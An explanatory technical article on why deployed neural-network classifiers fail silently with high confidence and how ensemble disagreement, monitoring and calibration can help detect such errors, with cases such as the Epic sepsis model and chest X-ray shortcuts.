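# Silent failure of deployed neural networks and its detection by disagreement among models

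## What is a silent failure?

A silent failure is a wrong output that a deployed computer system gives without an error message, an alarm or a drop in its reported confidence. Any software can fail this way, but neural networks are especially prone to it because they still produce an answer of the usual form, often with a high probability, when an input is unlike anything in their training data. One way to catch such failures is to give the same input to several models and check whether their answers differ. The failure and this method of detecting it are easiest to follow in a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes.

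### From pixels to a label

A neural network that classifies photographs takes in the pixel values, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one number for each class. These numbers are the class scores, or logits, and they can have any size and sign. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that class. Suppose the classes are cow and camel, and a photograph produces a logit of 1 for cow and 5 for camel. The softmax gives camel a probability of $e^5/(e^1+e^5)$, about 0.98, and cow the remaining 0.02. The classifier returns "camel" with a confidence of 98%, where confidence is the largest class probability. Since the probabilities must add up to one, this classifier cannot return "neither", and it would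 split the probability between cow and camel even for a photograph of a teapot.

Training sets the network's weights, which are the multipliers inside its layers. Engineers collect examples with known labels, run them through the network and change the weights in small steps to lower a measure of error. The usual measure is $-\log p_{\text{true}}$, averaged over the examples, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If engineers want a cow detector but supply only labelled photographs, the network can reach a low error through any computation that gives those photographs the right labels, whether or not it detects cows.

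### A cow on sand

Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. At least two rules fit these photographs perfectly, so one model may have learned to classify them by the animal and another by the ground.

| Photograph | Animal model | Background model |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass (in training) | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand (in training) | camel | camel |
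| Cow on sand (only after release) | cow | camel |

Both models label every training photograph correctly, and every test photograph too if the engineers drew the test set from the same collection, which is the usual check before release. But when shown a cow on a beach, the background model returns "camel", quite possibly with 98% confidence. Researchers call the ground a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

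In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated this situation, using an old and probably untrue story about a Pentagon tank detector that had learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of empty forests on dark days, and fine-tuned an existing image model on them. The model separated the training pictures perfectly, but it no longer cleanly separated new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely correlated. A second rule that also explained the original labels sorted the new pictures correctly. This is a short company post with no accuracy figures, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

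The beach photograph is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates several kinds of shift with a classifier that tells apes from bears. A blurred ape, or an ape of a breed missing from the training data, still fits one of the classifier's two classes, while a meerkat or a house number fits neither. The cow on sand is like the unfamiliar ape, because the correct answer, "cow", is available and the background model misses it. The paper criticizes one large branch of research on detecting unfamiliar inputs for testing its methods only on inputs that fit none of the classifier's classes, although a deployed classifier can fail just as badly on familiar classes in unfamiliar settings.

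Engineers can prevent some failures, for example by adding beach cows to the training set, and try to detect those that remain. Comparing models mostly helps with detection. A set of models that perform the same task is an ensemble, and each model in it is a member. If the animal model and the background model both classify the beach cow, the first returns "cow" and the second returns "camel". This disagreement shows an operator that something is wrong without the true label, but not yet which model is right. If both members had learned to classify animals by the ground, both would return "camel", and comparing them would not reveal the error.

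### What ordinary monitoring measures

A program that crashes stops running, writes an error to a log and may alert an engineer. The background model leaves no such evidence when it wrongly answers "camel", because "camel" is a permitted label with a valid probability, delivered on time. In an ordinary feed-forward network, both possible answers also take the same amount of computation, since the photograph goes through the same layers whichever logit ends up larger.

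Operators of online services typically monitor latency (how long a response takes), error logs and uptime (the share of time the service responds). As Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness*, these measures show whether a response came but not whether it was right.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 image-analysis algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. The paper distinguishes technical failures, such as a machine running out of memory, from algorithmic failures, in which the code finishes but produces a useless output, such as an outline drawn around the wrong region. Automatic emails report the technical failures. Counts of weekly runs also revealed that scans had stopped reaching one algorithm because someone had changed the text describing them. To find algorithmic failures,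 the clinic needs a person to look at the output. One algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed technically, and specialists then had to draw the outlines from scratch, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. Everyone involved knew about these failures, but a plausible outline in the wrong place would have caused no delay unless someone checked it.

Comparing a model's outputs with the true outcomes, or labels, can reveal a silent failure, but labels can be hard to obtain. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organisation. For one of them, the true outcomes arrived 24 to 72 hours after the prediction, and for another, 3 to 14 days after. Meanwhile, predictions continued and performance drifted away from the pre-release test results. Some signals that need no labels, such as a rise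 in missing inputs, gave earlier warning. Labels can also be incomplete, or the system itself can distort them, because a doctor who acts on a prediction may change the outcome that would have tested it.

Sometimes the correct labels never become available. Hospitals normally find reading errors in X-rays by having radiologists audit one another's reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that this source of corrections disappears if software reports "normal" chest X-rays on its own. It proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the films that the software has passed as normal. That would work, but it means paying for labels, and a small sample will contain few examples of a rare mistake. Monitoring in radiology is generally less systematic. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, it often relies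 on informal user feedback, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented deployment of this kind is a model that Epic Systems released in 2018 to predict sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages organs and can kill quickly. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. The model was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record into a risk score. Unlike a deep network, it had no hidden layers, and its failure shows that simple models can fail silently too. Hundreds of hospitals ran it, and it recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

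In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The team's main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

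At the alert threshold the team examined, the model raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, adds that only 12% of the patients with an alert had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight of them to find one case. Staff could notice these false alarms and complain about them. The silent failures were the missed cases, because a low score for a patient with sepsis looked like any other low score.

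Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures comes from the training labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from patients whose alert came after a clinician had intervened. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) adds that the original model also used antibiotics as an input. If so, an antibiotic order could predict the label well in the training data, as sand does for the camel, but be of little use for a patient whom no doctor has yet noticed.

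Epic disputed the Michigan study, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong, and attributed the difference to the definition of sepsis and its timing. Later evidence mostly supports the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients or stays and found an AUROC of 0.65. But results varied enormously between hospitals, so a hospital could not have learned from the average whether the model worked on its own wards. Wong and colleagues, working with four health systems, measured AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 for the same original model.

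Epic replaced the model in 2022 with a different type, gradient-boosted trees, which each hospital can adjust to its own records. Wong and colleagues found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the new version at the same four health systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

### Cameras in the glare

A more recent case concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which Tesla says runs on neural networks. FSD depends entirely on cameras, and a separate "degradation detection system" is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired them and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the system may have failed to do this. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*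 (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggests that an updated version of the detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

This is still an alleged defect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, requests more data and raises the possibility that the drivers did not know their cars had met conditions the software could not handle. Unlike Epic, Tesla had built a monitor for this type of failure, and the suspicion is that the monitor failed along with the system it was monitoring.

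### How many failures are silent?

Nobody has a good estimate of how common silent failures are. Bajaj, an independent researcher, collected 36 publicly documented incidents from court records, regulatory filings, company post-mortems and the press, and judged 19 of them (53%) to be silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. In one of the incidents, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, under a policy that did not exist.

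The 53% is a weak estimate of how often failures are silent. Bajaj chose the incidents and decided which were silent. A second annotator labelled 20 of them by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all 20, but did not judge whether they were silent. The collection includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 sub-postmasters but did not use machine learning. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of evaluation, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition; without that category the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. The 53% excludes another 14 incidents in the dataset, which are synthetic. Selection also biases the figure in both directions, because incidents reach a court or a newspaper when they have done harm, and a failure that nobody has noticed cannot be on the list.

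Bajaj's definitions are more useful than the count. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of monitors that an operator has installed, and let $\mathcal{M}^*$ be the set of all monitors that one could build from the signals the system makes available. A failure is invisible if every monitor in $\mathcal{M}$ reads within its normal range. The blindness is *incidental* if some monitor in $\mathcal{M}^*$ would have caught the failure. If none would have, it is *structural*, and only a new source of information can help. The blindness in the case of Air Canada's chatbot looks incidental, since checking its answers against the airline's published policy would have exposed the invented rule.

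Whether a failure is structurally invisible or incidental depends heavily on which signals count as available. If an operator keeps only the label, the confidence and the response time, the beach cow may be structurally invisible. If the operator also keeps the photograph, the failure is incidental, because the animal model's output can be computed from the photograph and would have been "cow". If a patient's infection has not yet altered anything in the medical record, no model could detect it from that record, however many were used. Bajaj considers most of the deployment failures in three of the review's categories (model drift, integration and evaluation) to be incidental. Comparing models might therefore detect some of them, but the definition only requires that a suitable monitor could exist. Somebody still has to build it without knowing in advance which photographs will be misclassified.

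## Why is a classifier confident when it is wrong?

The background model has not malfunctioned when it labels the beach cow "camel" with 98% confidence. It is confidently wrong partly because the softmax and the training loss push confidence up regardless of which features the network uses, and partly because of the features it does use.

### No output for "none of these"

A classifier gives one of its known labels even to an input that fits none of them. In Google PAIR's interactive demonstration *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (2023), readers can turn a handwritten digit into something else, and the classifier still labels it as a digit. Miani (2026) points out in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* that the task has no right answer for these inputs, for example when a cat-and-dog network is shown a pizza.

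At best, "98% camel" means that if the photograph shows one of the known classes, it is 98% likely to be a camel. An output of 50% cat and 50% dog would be a sensible way to express ignorance about the pizza, but training a network only on cats and dogs does not teach it to respond that way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a network may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to have the features separating cats from dogs. The paper tested 14 models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the threshold for scores computed from the logits was set to accept 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, it also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the pictures from other collections. Low confidence was ambiguous too, because ordinary photographs containing several objects also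 produced it.

Adding an extra class for everything else does not fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues added one to a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as its examples. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. An extra class also would not help with the cow on the beach, because its correct label is already a class.

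### Confidence measures the gap between scores

With two classes, the softmax simplifies to

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)}}$$

so only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.88. So do scores of −8 and −10, although one might have hoped that two very low scores would signal "neither". Multiply 2 and 0 by five and the probability becomes 0.99995, with the same class in the lead and no new evidence about the photograph. Distance from the training data appears nowhere in the formula.

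A classifier could still be less confident on unfamiliar inputs if its scores for the different classes moved closer together. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, in a very common type of network, the scores move further apart on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For any given pattern of which units pass numbers on and which return zero, the whole network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. These patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own matrix and constant.

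Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The input moves outward along a straight line, which cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. If $v_k$ is the row of that region's matrix for class $k$, and $a_k$ the constant, then the gap between classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$z_k - z_l = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

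The first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second stays constant. As $\alpha$ increases, the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ eventually outscores all the others by a growing margin, and its probability approaches one. If the margin were $0.4\alpha - 1$, for example, the confidence would be 73% at $\alpha=5$, 95% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.9% at $\alpha=20$.

The theorem requires that no two classes share the same row in any region, a condition that a normally trained network is very unlikely to violate. It holds for almost every direction, except those in which two classes tie exactly. The more serious restriction is that inputs must be able to grow without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover photographs.

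Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they multiplied images of random noise by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they clipped the scaled images to the valid pixel range, both networks were still more than 95% confident on nearly all of them. Confidence was lower on less contrived inputs. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 80% confidence on pictures of house numbers, compared with 95% on its own test photographs, and the digit network averaged 46% on unscaled noise.

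Dividing all the scores by a constant does not invalidate the theorem, because $\alpha$ then only has to grow by the same factor. Changing the architecture can prevent the overconfidence. Hein and colleagues proved that in a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from closeness to stored examples, the class probabilities approach equality as the input moves far from the data.

Many current networks use smooth units instead of ReLUs, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that results about ReLUs do not carry over automatically. In their test, though, the output of a network using GELU, a smooth unit, diverged on both sides of the training data. Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, makes a bigger difference. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved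 that in infinitely wide networks trained with a squared-error loss, one such step keeps the average output bounded however far the input moves. Confidence can still be high when the output is bounded, since a gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995. Predictions can also reach their limiting behaviour without the input moving extremely far. In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026), where time is the input that grows, predictions reached their limiting distribution within a few years of the last observations.

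The beach cow is not far away in this sense, since its pixels are as ordinary as those of any holiday photograph. The theorem shows that high confidence is poor evidence that an input is familiar. The gap is so large for this photograph because of how the network was trained.

### Training keeps widening the gap

For two classes, the training loss on a photograph depends only on the margin $m$, the amount by which the correct class leads:

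$$-\log p_{\text{true}} = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

The label is correct as soon as $m$ is positive, but the loss never reaches zero. It is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.00005 at 10. If a network already labels every training photograph correctly, doubling all the weights and constants in its last layer doubles every margin, which lowers the loss without changing any label. Training therefore keeps increasing the margins, though more and more slowly as the loss flattens out.

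Mistakes on training examples would limit this growth, because a large gap in favour of the wrong class produces a large loss, about 10 at $m=-10$. Once the network fits every training example, no such mistakes remain. The enlarged weights also apply to new photographs, so they widen the gap on the beach cow just as they do on a real camel.

Engineers usually add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, measured how far the margins grow with and without it in small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that learned arithmetic with remainders. The margins went on growing after the networks had memorised their training examples. Without weight decay they kept rising, but with it they levelled off at about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$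 is a small constant in the training algorithm. For the usual $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, that is a margin of 18.4, or a confidence of 99.999999%.

These were toy problems, trained long past memorisation, and an image classifier would normally stop well before such margins. Barron and colleagues also had to repair a rounding error to see the effect cleanly. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the loss rounds to zero at a margin of about 16.6, so the pressure eventually stops, but only far beyond any confidence that an operator would question. Hein and colleagues had also used weight decay, in a milder setting, and still got 80% on house numbers.

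### The hospital in the X-ray

Training widens gaps along whatever features separate the labels, and these may be the wrong features. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a well-known medical example. Its 158,323 chest X-rays came from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Indiana University's hospital network. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

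A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its scores on each training source separately are more informative than this drop. It reached 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, both lower than its score on the mixture, as we would expect if it was partly telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient is already a good way to find it in the mixture. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached 0.861.

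A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient gave strong clues, but most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This does not yet prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital to make its predictions. To test that, the team built artificial training sets, all with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. When the hospitals had equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The network had learned to rely on the hospital, which raised its score in the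 usual test, on patients from the same hospitals, but made it worse at detecting pneumonia.

The figures for Indiana are imprecise because it contributed only 39 pneumonia cases, and Mount Sinai's high rate partly reflects a looser labelling rule that counted pneumonia when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. The study also measured how well the network ranked patients, which provides little direct evidence about its confidence. Training at a single hospital would not necessarily avoid the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards every time. The researchers noticed that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers only when they went through the images by hand.

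A fall in accuracy on new data does not by itself show that a network relies on a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a network for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays. Its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second, generally more recent set from the same institution, so a change of hospital could not explain the fall. Zech's artificial training sets are stronger evidence of a shortcut because they change the suspected shortcut while holding the overall rate of disease fixed.

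In the X-rays, hospital and disease were correlated, but not perfectly. About two-thirds of the Mount Sinai images had no pneumonia label, so the training data contained plenty of counterexamples. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this situation from a complete correlation, in which the shortcut and the intended feature always agree during training, as with the cows and camels. When the correlation is complete, more data of the same kind cannot show which feature is the right one.

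### Equal test scores, different rules

Underspecification also occurs in much simpler models than neural networks. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A model with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ grows by 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$. Both fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts less than 5%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of example to introduce the problem, then shows that it also occurs in image, medical and language models.

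In their main image experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same data with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. They then compared the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, artificially damaged versions of those pictures, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

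| Test pictures | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ImageNet, motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ImageNet, altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies had nearly the same accuracy on the ordinary test. On pixelated pictures their accuracies varied more than twenty times as much, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its accuracy on these. Accuracies varied much less on ObjectNet, but models with similar accuracies can still give different answers. Two copies gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet pictures and 51% of the ObjectNet pictures. Some of that increase is expected, because models that are wrong more often have more opportunities to differ.

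D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to find diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last stage of training. For the four camera types in the training data, the relationship between reported probability and actual frequency of disease was almost the same in two of these networks. For a fifth, unfamiliar camera type, the relationship differed between the two. The ordinary test therefore did not show how the networks' confidence would relate to the frequency of disease on that camera, or which answers they would give. A similar experiment with skin photographs was less conclusive because much of the variation between skin types could have been chance.

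In language models, the effect appeared as a reliance on gender stereotypes as a shortcut, to a degree that depended on the random seed. The team fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, many times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the task, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

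D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a *structural* failure, in which the shortcut improves the test score. The pneumonia network's failure was structural, since identifying the hospital helped on the mixed test. Training it again with another seed would probably produce another network that used the hospital. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal an arbitrary choice between rules, because separately trained members may learn different ones. It is less likely to reveal a shortcut that improves the test score, because training favors that shortcut in every member.

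More recent work has kept the basic diagnosis. Daniels and colleagues, for example, treat complete correlations as a problem that the labelled training data alone cannot solve. Larger models and datasets have helped but have not removed the difficulty. D'Amour and colleagues found large differences between copies of a model pre-trained on 300 million images. Five years later, Li and colleagues found that even in the largest model they tested, the internal representations of some unfamiliar images did not separate them from familiar ones.

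### The causes together, in one cow

A small model shows how all this combines. Let $a$ be −1 for a cow and +1 for a camel, and let $b$ be −1 for grass and +1 for sand. Suppose the classifier computes the lead of "camel" over "cow" as

$$g = w_a a + w_b b$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ say how heavily it relies on the animal and the ground. In training, $a$ and $b$ are always equal, so the correct class always leads by $w_a+w_b$. The loss depends only on this sum. For the beach cow, $a=-1$ and $b=+1$, and the lead of "camel" is $w_b-w_a$.

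| $w_a$ (animal) | $w_b$ (ground) | Confidence in training | Answer for the beach cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | cow, 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | tie, 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 98% | camel, 88% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | camel, 98% |

All four classifiers have the same training loss and would score the same on test photographs like those they were trained on. Which one the engineers get depends on accidents such as the random seed, or on which feature is easier for the network to learn. If the engineers train for longer and both weights double, the third classifier's confidence in "camel" rises from 88% to 98%. None of the four has a softmax output to indicate that the combination of cow and sand was absent from its training data.

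A better confidence score could expose the third classifier's error. This classifier still gives the animal some weight, so its lead on the beach cow is smaller than on any training photograph. Even after the weights double, it is 98% confident on the beach cow and 99.97% confident on the training set. A threshold between those two values would catch the error, but someone would have to know where to set it.

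The fourth classifier, however, gives the beach cow exactly the same two scores as a real camel on sand, because the cow is a typical camel under the rule it has learned. No threshold, rescaling or other calculation on those scores can tell the cow from the camel.

A real network computes more than its final scores, and its earlier layers may retain some of the information missing from those scores. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) examined an image classifier that summarises each picture in 768 numbers just before the last layer. Near any given picture, small changes to these numbers affect confidence, to a first approximation, along only one direction of the 768-dimensional space. Shin and Kim therefore combined confidence with a measure of how unusual the numbers were for the predicted class. Across five networks, this ranked errors at least as well as confidence alone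 in 382 of 385 tests. The gains were largest on naturally unusual pictures, but for two versions of the same network they were only 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC. If the background model still represents horns and legs somewhere, this approach might detect its error on the picture of a cow on a beach.

A network's internal representations may not contain the information needed to detect its error. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the network's internal representations of them lay from those of the training pictures. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A model that identifies animals by their backgrounds could also lack the necessary information, because it has never needed to use the animal itself. An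 operator would then need information from outside the model to detect its error, such as the answer of another model that does use the animal.

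## Can a model's own confidence expose its errors?

An operator can use a classifier's confidence to flag possible errors by accepting predictions that score at or above a chosen threshold and passing the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective classification, and say that the classifier abstains on the inputs sent to a person. The score can be the largest softmax probability or any other number computed for each prediction. The method catches errors only if wrong predictions tend to score lower than correct ones.

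### Ten photographs

Coverage is the share of all predictions that the operator accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{accepted predictions}}{\text{all predictions}} \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\text{accepted errors}}{\text{accepted predictions}}$$

Suppose a classifier labels ten photographs and gets three wrong, including the cow on the beach. The table lists all ten in order of the classifier's confidence, highest first. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the operator accepts the labels for that photograph and all those above it.

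| Confidence | Label | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | correct | 10% | 0% |
| 98% | correct | 20% | 0% |
| 97% | wrong (beach cow) | 30% | 33% |
| 95% | correct | 40% | 25% |
| 92% | correct | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | correct | 60% | 17% |
| 85% | correct | 70% | 14% |
| 75% | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 65% | correct | 90% | 22% |
| 55% | wrong | 100% | 30% |

At a threshold of 90%, the operator accepts six predictions, one of which is wrong. That error, the beach cow, remains a silent failure, while the other two errors go to a person. To catch the beach cow, the operator would have to set the threshold above 97%, and a person would then have to check eight photographs, five of which the classifier had labelled correctly.

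The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises all thresholds in one number, and lower is better. In this example it is roughly the average of the last column, 0.187. It would be 0.065 if the three errors had the lowest scores and 0.629 if they had the highest. Scores unrelated to correctness would give about 0.3, the overall error rate. AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on the order of its scores, so researchers who care only about the order often subtract the best AURC possible at that accuracy. The difference, here 0.122, is the excess AURC. They also use AUROC, which in this setting is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random error. The correct prediction scores higher in 15 of the 21 pairs in the example, so the AUROC is 0.71.

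### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right: of all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

To measure departures from this, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

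where $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $m$. In the example, the six predictions at 90% or above have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 83%. The other four average 70% confidence and 50% accuracy. With these two bins the ECE is 0.15, all of it overconfidence.

A well-calibrated classifier does not necessarily give its correct predictions higher confidence than its errors. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of its inputs and reports 90% confidence on every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold accepts either everything or nothing, and the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5. Another classifier with the same accuracy might report 60% confidence whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong. It is badly calibrated, yet a threshold of 58% would reject all of its errors and nothing else.

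For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues argue that an operator who only wants to accept or reject predictions needs a good ranking and doesn't need calibration. Calibration matters when a person reads the confidence score and acts on it. To set a threshold, the operator can use labelled examples to find the score above which, say, no more than 5% of predictions are wrong. Jaeger and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a target risk of 15%. The threshold kept the risk close to the target on ordinary test pictures, but the guarantee began to fail when they corrupted the pictures. An operator whose inputs have shifted may therefore not know how much risk a threshold allows.

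A calibrated confidence score also misses some errors by definition. Among 10,000 predictions made with 98% confidence, about 200 should be wrong, and a threshold of 98% accepts all 200 errors.

### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the best-known study of calibration, found that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network had an expected calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, against 4.9% for a much less accurate five-layer design from the 1990s. Calibration was worse in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay. During one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on test images rose, so the network became more accurate as its probabilities got worse.

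Guo and colleagues recommended a very simple correction, temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples held back from training. This reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its predicted labels. More flexible corrections mostly did no better.

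But temperature scaling does very little to catch silent failures. In the cow-and-camel classifier, a lead of 4 for "camel" gives a confidence of 98%, which $T=2$ lowers to 88% whether the image shows a real camel or a cow on a beach. With two classes, $T$ divides every lead by the same factor, so the order of predictions by confidence cannot change, though with more classes it can change slightly. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) examine why selective classifiers fall short of an ideal one that accepts all its correct predictions first. They conclude that corrections that only stretch or squeeze the scores rarely help, and that only corrections using the network's internal features improve the order much. Part of the shortfall comes from inherently ambiguous inputs, and no reordering can fix that part.

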